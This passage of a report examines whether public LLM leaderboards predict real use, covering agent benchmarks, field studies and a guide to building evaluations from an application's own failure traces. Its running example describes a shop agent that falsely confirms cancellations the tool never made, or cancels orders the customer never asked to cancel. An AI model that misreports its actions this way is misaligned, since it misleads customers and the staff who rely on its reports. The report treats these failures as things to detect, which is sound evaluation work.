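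*The Open Agent Leaderboard*, which publishes Exgentic's results, showed how much the agent matters when the model stays the same. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 73% of tasks with one agent, at $8.54 a task, and in 62% with another, at $3.78. Gemini 3 Pro also reached 62%, at $0.66 a task. The choice of model still explained most of the differences in success, which gives some support for using model rankings to draw up a shortlist. But success rates alone would not have shown a team the nearly sixfold difference in price between the two systems that scored 62%.

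Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separated the influence of the model from that of the harness. They analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks and asked how stable a ranking would be if someone repeated the evaluation under other conditions. Their measure, reliability, runs from 0 to 1. For a ranking of models on one benchmark it is

reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × harness)/h + V(rest)/(th))

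V stands for variance, t for the number of tasks and h for the number of harnesses. V(model) measures differences between models that hold across tasks and harnesses. V(model × task) is large if different models do well on different tasks, and V(model × harness) is large if different models do well with different harnesses. The square root of reliability is the correlation between models' measured standings and their average standings over all such tasks and harnesses.

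On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which supplied most of the data, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, each consisting of one model in one harness. For the models themselves it was only 0.15 to 0.84, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.38 to 0.92. A public agent leaderboard can thus be a very dependable guide to the systems it lists, but the shop wants to take the model out of a listed system and put it into its own harness, so the lower figures apply.

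Adding tasks to the benchmarks would hardly improve reliability. As t grows, the second and fourth terms in the denominator approach zero, but the harness term doesn't. If V(model) and V(model × harness) are equal and the benchmark uses two harnesses, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67, however many tasks there are. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited additional tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

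Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks worked much better, raising the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues also checked their results against four outside benchmarks. A plain average of the nine scores had a mean tau of 0.46 with these benchmarks, while an estimate of each model's ability that adjusted for harnesses and missing results reached 0.79. For τ²-bench, which tests customer-service conversations, the plain average ordered 10 of 15 model pairs correctly and the adjusted estimate ordered 14 correctly.

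That last result is encouraging for the shop, but it is based on six models, and the interval for the adjusted tau runs from 0.38 to 0.98. The nine benchmarks also included an earlier version of the same customer-service test, which made the comparison easier than one with an unfamiliar task.

Even so, a broad average may not identify the best model for a particular kind of work. In the *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025), the overall winner had the highest score in only one of eight scenarios.

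### The same models with a different outcome measure

A correlation also depends on how researchers measure success on the second task. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write part of a program that searches for formulas to fit data. The program keeps a population of candidate formulas, selects some as parents and combines them into new ones. Each model wrote ten versions of the rule for selecting parents. The researchers ran every version on 12 datasets with five random splits, and measured how well the resulting formulas fitted both the data used in the search and data held back from it.

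They then compared the results with the models' public benchmark scores.

| Public benchmark | Models with a score | Rho with fit to data used in the search | Rho with fit to new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 6 | 0.94 | -0.20 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

The correlations in the table use each model's median result. People who fit formulas usually want them to work on new data, and SWE-bench Verified is a much weaker guide to that than to the measure in the third column, which it appears to predict perfectly.

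Small changes produced the fall from 1.00 to 0.60. On new data, the models in second to fifth place had median R² values of 0.548, 0.547, 0.546 and 0.541. Xiaomi's mimo-v2-flash, which has the lowest SWE-bench score of the five, moved up to third place by less than 0.001. The correlation of 1.00 is just as fragile. Zhang and colleagues computed 48 correlations between eight public benchmarks and six outcome measures, some of them on only three models. Three models have only six possible orders, so one such comparison in six would give a rho of 1 by chance.

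Even running the same benchmark in a different way can change how models rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own model rankings on 14 benchmarks with those from HELM, another collection of benchmark results. HELM's prompts included worked examples, and the paper's did not. The mean correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four, where a model had to write a label in exactly the expected form. Only three models were in both sets, so each benchmark's correlation could take only four values (-1, -0.5, 0.5 or 1) unless models tied. Still, exact form matters to the shop too, because its software will reject a tool call with the order number in the wrong place.

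### Contamination and new test items

Models that have already seen some of a benchmark's questions may score too high, but this contamination changes their ranking only when some models benefit more than others. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, tried to measure contamination by pairing public benchmarks with private tests in the same field. They plan to build new private tests from recent research papers every six months, use them once and then publish them. In these tests, models put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with the right sentences, or choose the passage that comes next.

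The score for each pair of tests is the gap between public and private accuracy divided by the average of the two. A model with 60% on the public test and 20% on the private one would score 40/40 = 1. The overall score adds a similar term for tests without a partner. Among 14 open models, the overall score ranged from 0.48 to 1.41, with the highest values in the Qwen and Phi families.

These numbers probably overstate contamination, because the two tests in a pair differ in more than their age. Answering an economics question and reordering sentences from an economics paper are different tasks, and a model may do worse on the second even if it never saw the first in training. Some private scores also look like the result of formatting failures. On reordering sentences from computer science papers, where guessing among four possible orders would give 25%, Qwen3-8B scored 31.0% and the larger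 Qwen3-14B scored 4.7%. Liang and colleagues cut off every response after 50 tokens, possibly before some models had answered. Comparing old and new questions of the same type and difficulty would measure contamination more accurately.

The private tests are a useful comparison with Arena because no model could have practised on their items. Their correlations with Arena's ranking were 0.76 for ordering sentences, 0.73 for choosing the next passage and 0.61 for filling gaps. The three private tests correlated with one another at 0.86. Arena's votes therefore reflect some of the ability that these tests measure, even though Arena's users do not judge the order of sentences in research papers.

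Arena's ranking did worse in a study of forecasting. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when a company changes something. Its ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking at predicting real changes, and it placed the better forecaster higher in 89% of pairs. Ranking the models by price did so in 67% of pairs, and Arena's text ranking, which listed 11 of the models, did so in 60%.

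With 11 models in random order, the share of correct pairs would have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so 60% is compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. The researchers' own figure of 0.92 is also uncertain, because it falls to 0.73 without two changes at US banks, and the differences between the models' real-change scores were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The comparison still favours a test built for the task over a general ranking.

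### Why the correlations differ

| Study | Models or systems | Outcome | Agreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, equal tuning | 61 open models | Other benchmarks, 24 in all | Tau 0.52 untuned, 0.76 tuned | Models differ in size by a factor of 200 |
| Lushtaku and colleagues | 20 popular Arena models | Arena votes, predicted by LLM judges | Rho 0.67 to 0.78 | Wide intervals |
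| *SHELF* | 24 embedding models | The same task on other texts | Rho 0.96 | Not models that write text |
| Gevers and Daelemans | 23 open models | Eight language tasks | Mean rho 0.25 to 0.38 for accuracy | Small outcome tasks, older models |
| Patel and colleagues, planning | 20 contest entries | Hidden scenarios | Rho 0.69 | 11 scenarios, one model |
| Patel and colleagues, execution | 13 contest entries | Hidden scenarios | Rho -0.13 | 11 scenarios, one model |
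| Exgentic | Agents combined with models | Six agent benchmarks, in pairs | Rho 0.32 to 0.85 | Few different models |
| Hardy and colleagues | 6 to 20 models | Four outside agent benchmarks | Mean tau 0.46 plain, 0.79 adjusted | Few models in common |
| Zhang and colleagues, formula search | 5 models | Fit to old and new data | Rho 1.00 and 0.60 | Near-ties, many comparisons |
| Liang and colleagues | Models also ranked on Arena | Private tests from new papers | Rho 0.61 to 0.76 | Artificial tasks |
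| *RehearsalBench* | 11 models on Arena | Forecasts of real company changes | 60% of pairs (tau 0.20) | Few models |

Much of the variation comes from the range of models tested, since a wide range usually raises the correlation. But Gevers and Daelemans tested models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and still found little agreement on most of their tasks.

Rankings also hold better when the two tasks are similar. The correlation was 0.96 when models sorted new documents by the same method, but almost zero between tests of common sense and implied meaning. Task names and categories were a poor guide to similarity, so a team would have to compare what the model does in each task, including the form of the answer and the tools it uses.

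Rankings also agree more across tests when every model has had the same practice, and less when some developers have trained their models for one of the tests. Public leaderboards rank models as developers supply them, and those models have had unequal preparation.

Small samples account for many of the extreme values. By a standard approximation, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of about -0.60 to 0.97 with five models, 0.21 to 0.82 with 20, and 0.41 to 0.74 with 60. Most of the agent studies are near the low end of this range in number of models, so a correlation of 1.00 or -0.13 from one of them should barely change a team's expectations.

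Nearly all of these outcome measures are other tests, not deployed products. Two tests often share features that a product lacks, such as multiple-choice answers, tidy inputs and a single correct solution, and a model that handles those features well will do well on both. This makes tests agree more with each other than with a product. But noise in small outcome tests hides some real agreement. We can't tell from these studies which effect is larger for a shop that uses a model to cancel orders.

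## Field studies: benchmark scores beside results with real users

A smaller group of studies looks beyond test scores at what people do with a model's output, such as which code a developer keeps, whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch, or what someone with a bad headache decides after asking a chatbot. Results with people are usually worse than benchmark scores, but the difference doesn't always affect the choice of model.

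Suppose three models handle 95%, 90% and 85% of cancellations correctly in a test, and 75%, 70% and 65% in the live shop. The test scores were 20 points too high for every model, but they put the models in the right order. The shop could have used the test to choose a model, but not to decide whether the agent was ready for release. If the live figures had been 65%, 70% and 75%, the model with the highest test score would have been the worst of the three in the live shop.

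Either kind of gap can arise because real users bring different tasks, apply a stricter standard of success, or have to explain the problem to the model and then act on its answer.

### Code completions in developers' own editors

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brought Arena's voting method into the editor where developers write code. A free extension for Visual Studio Code showed two suggested completions from different models, one above the other. Developers could accept one with a keystroke, which counted as a vote, or ignore both and keep typing. The extension ordered the suggestions randomly and waited for the slower model before showing either, so neither position nor speed favoured one model. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

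The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the votes and compared the resulting order with five public rankings.

| Public ranking | Spearman's rho with developers' choices |
|---|---|
| Arena, coding prompts | 0.62 |
| Arena, all prompts | 0.48 |
| LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench (fixed coding tasks) | -0.15 to 0.10 |

At a correlation of 0.62, developers prefer the higher-ranked of two random models about 71% of the time. At 0.10, they prefer it 53% of the time, barely above chance. Both correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only ten models. The 95% interval runs from about -0.02 to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.62, and from about -0.57 to 0.69 for the correlation of 0.10. The fixed benchmarks are therefore unlikely to be a close guide to what developers accept, while Arena's coding ranking could be anything from useless to excellent.

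Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. The three fixed benchmarks use one programming language and consist mostly of self-contained problems, while the extension's users worked in 103 languages on web pages, server code and machine-learning pipelines. Only 18% of their work was algorithm design, the main subject of coding competitions. Most of their work was infilling, which means writing code that fits between existing lines. Only 40% of Arena's coding prompts contained any code, and 2.6% were requests for infilling.

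Chi and colleagues also split their own votes to see which differences affected the results. They counted the pairs of models whose win rate changed by more than 16.6 percentage points between two kinds of work.

| Comparison | Pairs that changed, of 45 |
|---|---|
| Web and server code against algorithm design | 14 |
| Long against short surrounding code | 8 |
| Infilling against continuing at the end | 7 |
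| Other languages against Python | 3 |

Each pair averaged only about 258 votes before the split, so some of these changes are due to chance. Still, the programming language seems to have mattered least, even though it is the first thing a team would look for in a benchmark's description.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers prompted the models and processed their output. Chat models learn to write from beginning to end, and at first they were almost unusable for infilling. The researchers told them to repeat a little of the code before and after the gap, then removed the repeated code from the output. On a separate test, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 7.4% to 49%. A team that skipped this step would have seen a much larger difference between those two models.

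Ratings based on votes only compare models with one another, so the study is evidence of how the models rank, not of how well any of them performs in absolute terms. The models date from 2024. A vote shows that a developer accepted the code, typically after seven seconds, but doesn't show whether the code was still there the next day.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that people reported to open-source software projects. A model writes a patch for each problem, and automated tests check whether it works. In a real project, the maintainers also read a patch before they merge it into the project's code.

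METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid four active maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 patches by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch was written by a person or a model, or which model. To measure how strict they were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

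Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests. Averaged across the five models, the score based on maintainers' decisions was 24 percentage points lower than the score based on the tests, and 35 points lower without the adjustment. Many of the rejected patches were poor-quality code that was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the software, and some didn't solve the reported problem even though they passed the tests.

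This gap in level appeared in all three projects. Evidence on how the models rank appears only in an appendix, where METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time.

| Model | Reviewed patches that had passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |
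| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by either standard, but GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The rank correlation between the two time horizons is about 0.46. METR cautions that these estimates are unstable because the tasks vary little in length, and five models are too few to establish much. GPT-5 was also only narrowly second on the tests, where the top three models had 63, 61 and 60 passing patches. A team choosing among these three by test score could easily have picked the model whose code the maintainers liked least.

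Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. To check for this, METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed, and found valid ones for only one of 27 problems. METR's results also don't show that the models can't write mergeable code, because each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the style problems.

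The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. Later work has built stricter standards into automatic evaluation. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that gives the agent a project's testing and style guidelines and grades its patches for quality. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) measured how fast correct programs by 13 recent models ran. On one set of problems, 12 of the models passed more than 90% of their attempts, yet the slowest model's correct code took 1.6 times as long to run as the fastest's. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest code in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra did in the other five languages. Neither evaluation involved users, but the second shows that a stricter standard can still separate current models that look almost equal on correctness.

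The shop's own checks could have the same problem. Suppose code verifies that the agent cancelled the order the customer named and waited for the tool's confirmation. An agent that cancelled a jacket the customer only wanted to exchange for a larger size would pass, but a staff member reading the conversation would call that a failure.

### People asking a chatbot about symptoms

The maintainers in METR's study were experts judging finished work. A patient or customer has to describe the problem, often without knowing which details matter, and then decide what to do with the answer.

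*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse language models do on medical scenarios when members of the public use them than when they are tested alone. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two of ten scenarios written with doctors, such as the sudden onset of a severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. To test the models alone, the researchers gave them the scenarios and questions directly.

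| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right course of action, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| At least one relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions per participant's final answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without an assigned model chose the right course of action about as often and were better at naming relevant conditions, listing 0.55–0.67 per answer.

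The third row of the table shows where correct answers were lost. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation they did so only about 69% of the time. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left necessary information out of their first message. The models also misinterpreted what participants wrote. Two participants described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Roughly half of the remaining successes were lost when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

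Bean and colleagues checked whether two tests without human participants could have predicted these results. They first gave the models 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores had almost no correlation with the results of people using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their answers also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. The simulated patients' scores only weakly predicted how well people chose a course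 of action, and did not predict how well people identified conditions.

These comparisons show mainly that tests without real users don't predict which scenarios people will struggle with. Three models are too few to show whether such tests rank models correctly. Command R+ named relevant conditions least often when tested alone, and its users also listed the fewest, so it came last on that measure both times. But the gaps between models were much smaller with real users. GPT-4o alone beat Llama 3 by 16 points on the course of action, yet both models' users scored within about two points of the control group. A health service that had paid extra for GPT-4o's lead would therefore have gained almost nothing from it.

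All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether the people using them will also do better. Results also depend a lot on who the users are. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students worked on difficult cases, and those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students probably knew better than the general public what to tell the model and which suggestions to take seriously. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* tested a tool in 9,347 real consultations, but it compared one tool with none, so it can't help anyone choose between models.

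The shop's customers are more like the public than like the students. But they can say which jacket they mean, and the agent can look up their orders, so less information should go missing than in a conversation about symptoms.

### Comparisons inside live products

The most direct test of a leaderboard would be to randomly assign a live product's users to several of the leaderboard's models and compare the resulting ranking with the published one. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with rival public models. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from many companies, would be well placed to run one. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor's team noticed that public scores no longer matched developers' reactions and built its own benchmark.

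One likely reason for the gap in the literature is the number of customers a test requires. The shop would need about 5,300 customers per model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that handles 97% of cancellations correctly and one that handles 96%. Testing eight models would take more than 42,000 customers, some of whom would get a worse agent. Companies that run such tests also have little reason to tell competitors which model won.

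The closest substitutes come from companies testing versions of their own models. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compares offline benchmark scores with A/B tests, which randomly split users between two versions of a product. It covers 20 candidate models with complete A/B tests, from two phases of development, and five benchmarks, including an adaptation of HumanEval, a well-known public test of code writing.

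| Offline score | Result with users | Rho, first phase | Rho, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted HumanEval, multi-line gaps | Accepted code still there after five minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Replayed editing sessions, total score | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Replayed editing sessions, total score | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| LLM judge's ratio of acceptances to rejections | Suggestions dismissed | -0.71 | -0.45 |

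None of these correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, since each rests on ten experiments at most. The third row is still a useful warning, because candidates with higher scores on the replayed sessions tended to annoy developers more, perhaps because a model that makes more suggestions has more chances both to earn points and to interrupt. The fourth row is more encouraging, as candidates with better scores on that benchmark, which drew on past suggestions that users had accepted or rejected, tended to have fewer dismissals in both phases.

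The candidates were successive versions of one company's model, and most had already passed offline screening, so they covered a narrow range of quality. That would weaken the correlations even if the benchmarks were good. A team choosing among four leading models is also comparing candidates within a narrow range.

Changes outside the model had effects as large as those of a new model. In one experiment, users dismissed 12% more suggestions with the final Copilot model than with the previous system. In another, the same model was combined with four changes to how the editor displayed and stored suggestions, and users dismissed 10% fewer than with the previous system. Both results are only just significant on their own. But in a separate comparison with the model kept fixed, one change alone, stopping ignored suggestions from reappearing, cut dismissals by 22%.

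Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, had more data from a conversational assistant at Meta. They trained a classifier to predict from a reply whether the user would return within six hours, and ran each candidate version of the assistant on the same 4,832 conversations. They then used past experiments to build a formula that converts the classifier's scores, along with other information about the candidates, into a predicted change in engagement. They tested this formula, unchanged, on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments.

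The formula predicted a clear change in 75 comparisons and was right in 58 of them. In the other 17, the live experiment found no clear change, so the formula never predicted the wrong direction. The classifier's score alone predicted the wrong direction 31 times, always in comparisons between models of different capability tiers. The formula corrected these errors because it included the tier.

Comparing versions from different tiers resembles comparing models across a whole leaderboard, while comparing versions within a tier resembles choosing from a shortlist. When the two versions belonged to different tiers, the formula detected 33 of 35 real changes without a false alarm. Within a tier, it detected 25 of 33 and raised 17 false alarms. On another set of 157 comparisons, the best of five other evaluators in use at Meta was right in 44% of its predictions, compared with 73% for the researchers'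 own. All of these tools were built for the product in question, so it would be surprising if a public ranking, which is not, did better at telling similar models apart.

Engagement is also a doubtful goal for many applications. A customer who returns to the shop's agent within six hours may be pleased with it, or may be returning because her jacket still hasn't arrived.

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) compared rival models in live products. The platform randomly interrupts conversations in two apps, shows the user answers from different models and records which one the user prefers. By July 2025 it had 501,003 usable comparisons of more than 49 models. It concentrates on pairs with similar ratings, where a team most needs evidence. The prompts come from people using an app for their own purposes, so the ranking is closer to real use than LM Arena's. However, it still measures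 which answer users prefer, and they could prefer a convincing false confirmation here too.

### When a better model attracts harder requests

Even a live test can rank the worse model higher, because users change what they ask for. Hannah Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example with two models that draft emails for 100 users each. Both models produce usable drafts for 90% of routine emails. Most of the new model's drafts are excellent, so its users come back with difficult emails, while the old model's users mostly come back with routine ones. On difficult emails, the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%.

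| Second request | Routine | Difficult | Usable drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 10 | 75 of 90 |
| New model | 10 | 80 | 65 of 90 |

The new model is at least as good on both kinds of email, yet it loses the A/B test. On the old model's 90 requests, it would have produced 79 usable drafts. The live difference therefore has two parts:

65 - 75 = (79 - 75) + (65 - 79) = 4 - 14 = -10

The first part compares the models on the same requests, as an offline test does. The second comes entirely from the change in what users ask. Hannah Li proves that the two methods must rank the models in the same order if the first part is large enough compared with the shift in requests and how unevenly the new model performs. With two kinds of request, the second part is the change in the share of difficult requests multiplied by the drop in success on them. Here that is 70/90 × 20 percentage points,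 or about 16 points.

The shop can expect a much smaller shift, because few customers will place a complicated jacket order because their last cancellation went well. If difficult requests rose from 10% to 15% of the total, and the new model scored 20 points lower on them than on other requests, its live score would fall by one point. An offline test on the shop's past requests would then agree with a live experiment on which model was better whenever the new model led by more than a point, provided that the test measured success the same way and had enough examples to detect the lead.

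## How to build an evaluation set from an application's own failures

An offline test is most likely to agree with live results if it contains real customer requests and checks for the failures customers run into. The shop can find both in its agent's traces. In Husain and Shankar's hamel.dev guide to turning traces into tests, the team reads the traces first and decides what to measure only after seeing what goes wrong. In the projects they have worked on, Husain and Shankar spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation.

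### Reading the first 100 traces

The shop begins by collecting about 100 varied traces. A hundred consecutive conversations from a quiet Tuesday might nearly all concern a single order that hasn't shipped yet, so the team should look in several places:

- a random sample, which can turn up problems that nobody thought to look for
- a few conversations from each cluster of similar ones
- extreme cases, such as the longest conversations or those with the most tool calls
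- conversations that customers complained about

Complaints are a direct way to find failures, but a customer who has just received a false confirmation doesn't yet know anything is wrong. Husain and Shankar therefore recommend including some random traces in every batch.

One person who knows the customers well, such as the shop's head of customer service, should then read the traces. The hamel.dev guide calls this person a "benevolent dictator" and recommends one reader over a committee, because a single standard avoids endless disagreements. However, the reader's blind spots carry over into the evaluation set. If an organisation needs several readers, they should label the same traces separately and then discuss those they label differently.

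The expert reads at least 30 traces without help from AI and without a list of criteria, and writes a free note on anything that makes the product less useful. AI suggestions at this stage can bias the reader, and a checklist draws attention away from problems that aren't on it. The note describes what went wrong for the customer and leaves the cause for later. At first it covers only the earliest failure in the trace, because later ones often follow from it. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, add a pass or fail verdict, and suggest enough detail for a new employee to understand the note. For example:

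> The customer said the jacket was too small and asked what she could do. The agent failed because it cancelled her order when she wanted the next size up.

The expert also needs to see the order's status in the shop's database, since the conversation alone may not show whether a cancellation went through. A simple review screen can show the conversation and the order's status side by side. *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) includes instructions that a coding agent can follow to build one.

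After the first 30 notes, an AI agent can search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the expert accepts or rejects each suggestion. The expert keeps reading past 100 traces if additional traces still reveal new failure modes or change the definitions of existing ones. This stopping rule works best for common failures, because a failure that affects 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 random traces.

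### Grouping and counting the failures

The expert now sorts the notes into failure modes. A language model can propose the first grouping, but a person has to check it. In one of the guide's examples, a model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login issues, although they need different fixes. Husain and Shankar advise using fewer than ten main failure modes. For an apartment-leasing assistant that Husain worked on, the most frequent were awkward conversation flow, failure to hand over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling appointments.

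The table shows what the shop's list might look like. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Failure mode | Traces out of 100 | What the shop does next |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a cancellation without a clear reason | 12 | LLM judge |
| Confirms a cancellation before the tool succeeds | 9 | Code check |
| Cancels the wrong one of several orders | 7 | Code check |
| Cancels when the customer wanted something else | 6 | LLM judge |
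| Asks for an order number that the shop already has | 5 | Fix the prompt |
| Reports a shipped order without a tracking link | 3 | Build the feature |

The counts help the shop decide where to start, but the harm each failure does also matters. Unclear refusals are the most common failure in these traces, but cancelling the wrong order probably does the most harm. The team chose many of the traces for being unusual, so the counts don't show how often each failure happens across all customers. The team would need a purely random sample to estimate that.

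Two of the six failures don't need an automated test yet. The tracking link is a missing feature. The agent asks for order numbers because nobody told it to look them up, so the team should add that instruction and see whether the problem continues. Husain and Shankar would save LLM judges for failures that persist after simple fixes, because each judge needs at least 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance.

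### A code check and an LLM judge

If a rule can decide whether the agent failed, ordinary code should apply it. For false confirmations, each test case contains the customer's messages, a test copy of her orders and a prepared response from the cancellation tool. When the cancellation ought to succeed, the check passes only if:

1. the agent called the cancellation tool with the correct order number
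2. the tool reported success
3. the order's status in the test database changed to "cancelled"
4. the agent told the customer about the cancellation only after the first three steps

In other cases, the tool returns an error or no answer, and the check passes only if the agent never claims success. A simple rule may need only a few examples, as long as every condition has some that should pass and some that should fail.

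The fourth step is the hardest to code, because an agent can confirm a cancellation in many ways. A search for the word "cancelled" would miss "that's all taken care of" and wrongly catch "I haven't cancelled it yet". The shop could avoid this problem by having its software send every confirmation from a fixed template, so the code only has to look for that template.

No such rule can decide whether a customer wanted a cancellation in the first place. The instructions for an LLM judge might read:

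> Decide whether the agent cancelled an order that the customer had not clearly asked or agreed to cancel. A complaint, a question about cancelling or a request for another size does not count as a request to cancel. If the customer's wish was unclear and the agent asked her before acting, answer Pass. Otherwise, answer Fail if the agent cancelled such an order and Pass if it did not.

This judge needs the conversation up to the cancellation and the details of the cancelled order, but not the shop's whole catalogue, because irrelevant material can make its decisions worse. A separate judge checks for unclear refusals, since the hamel.dev guide says the most common mistake is using one judge to catch many kinds of error.

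Before the team relies on the judge, the expert labels 100 to 200 examples for this failure mode, including both passes and failures. The team can put 10–20% of them in the judge's prompt as worked examples. Another 40–45% form a development set, which the team uses to compare the judge's decisions with the expert's and rewrite the prompt where they disagree. The team keeps the last 40–45% for a single final test, because a prompt that has been rewritten many times may work better on the development examples than on new ones.

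With 160 labels, the shop could put 24 in the prompt and 68 in each of the other two sets. The guide recommends 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in both, so each needs at least 60 examples. With only 100 labels, each set would have at most 45. If the agent makes this mistake in 6% of conversations, the shop would have to read about 1,300 random traces to find 80 failures. Searching the traces for words such as "exchange" and "size" would be much faster.

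### Why pass or fail, and why not "helpfulness"

Husain and Shankar favor pass/fail labels over a scale from 1 to 5, which many engineers prefer because it seems to carry more information. They argue that readers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and choose the middle when unsure. They also argue that a scale needs more examples to detect a difference, which is doubtful as a general rule. If readers could measure quality exactly, and it followed a normal curve, splitting it into pass and fail at the midpoint would require about 57% more examples to detect the same small improvement. Pass/fail needs fewer examples only if it makes the labels much more consistent.

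There is some evidence that narrow yes/no questions make grading faster and more consistent. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* compared them with traditional rating scales for grading answers on metabolic health. Both experts and non-experts agreed with one another more when they used the yes/no questions, and they took about half as long. For the version that used only relevant questions, Google Research had three medical experts decide by majority vote which ones applied. The yes/no questions were more specific than the ratings, though, so the improvement may come partly from clearer questions.

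Narrow questions can also record gradual progress. A team can check separately for each of five facts that an answer should contain, instead of rating the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, does this with 48,562 yes/no criteria that physicians wrote, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). If a team wants a numeric scale, a short one may be better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that human raters and LLM judges agreed most on the one from 0 to 5 and least on the one from 0 to 10.

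A good rating scale doesn't help if the judge is asked the wrong question. Suppose the cancellation tool returns an error, but the agent writes that it has cancelled the jacket and that the refund will arrive by Friday. The reply is polite, clear and complete, so a judge that reads only the reply could give it full marks for helpfulness. Even if the judge sees the error and gives a low mark, a few such cases would hardly change the average over thousands of pleasant conversations. LLM judges also tend to rate helpfulness too generously. In tests of shopping assistants, *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) found that LLM judges largely agreed with people about whether the assistant had completed the task, but overestimated its helpfulness and how satisfied people were.

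In *Evals* (2024), notes from a session advising the maker of an app for family caregivers, Husain says nobody knows whether a rise in a generic score from 3.72 to 4.2 means a system has improved. A fall in false confirmations from nine to two per 100 conversations is much easier to interpret. Teams can still use generic scores to find traces to read, for example by sorting conversations by score and looking at the highest and lowest.

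### Standards that change as people read

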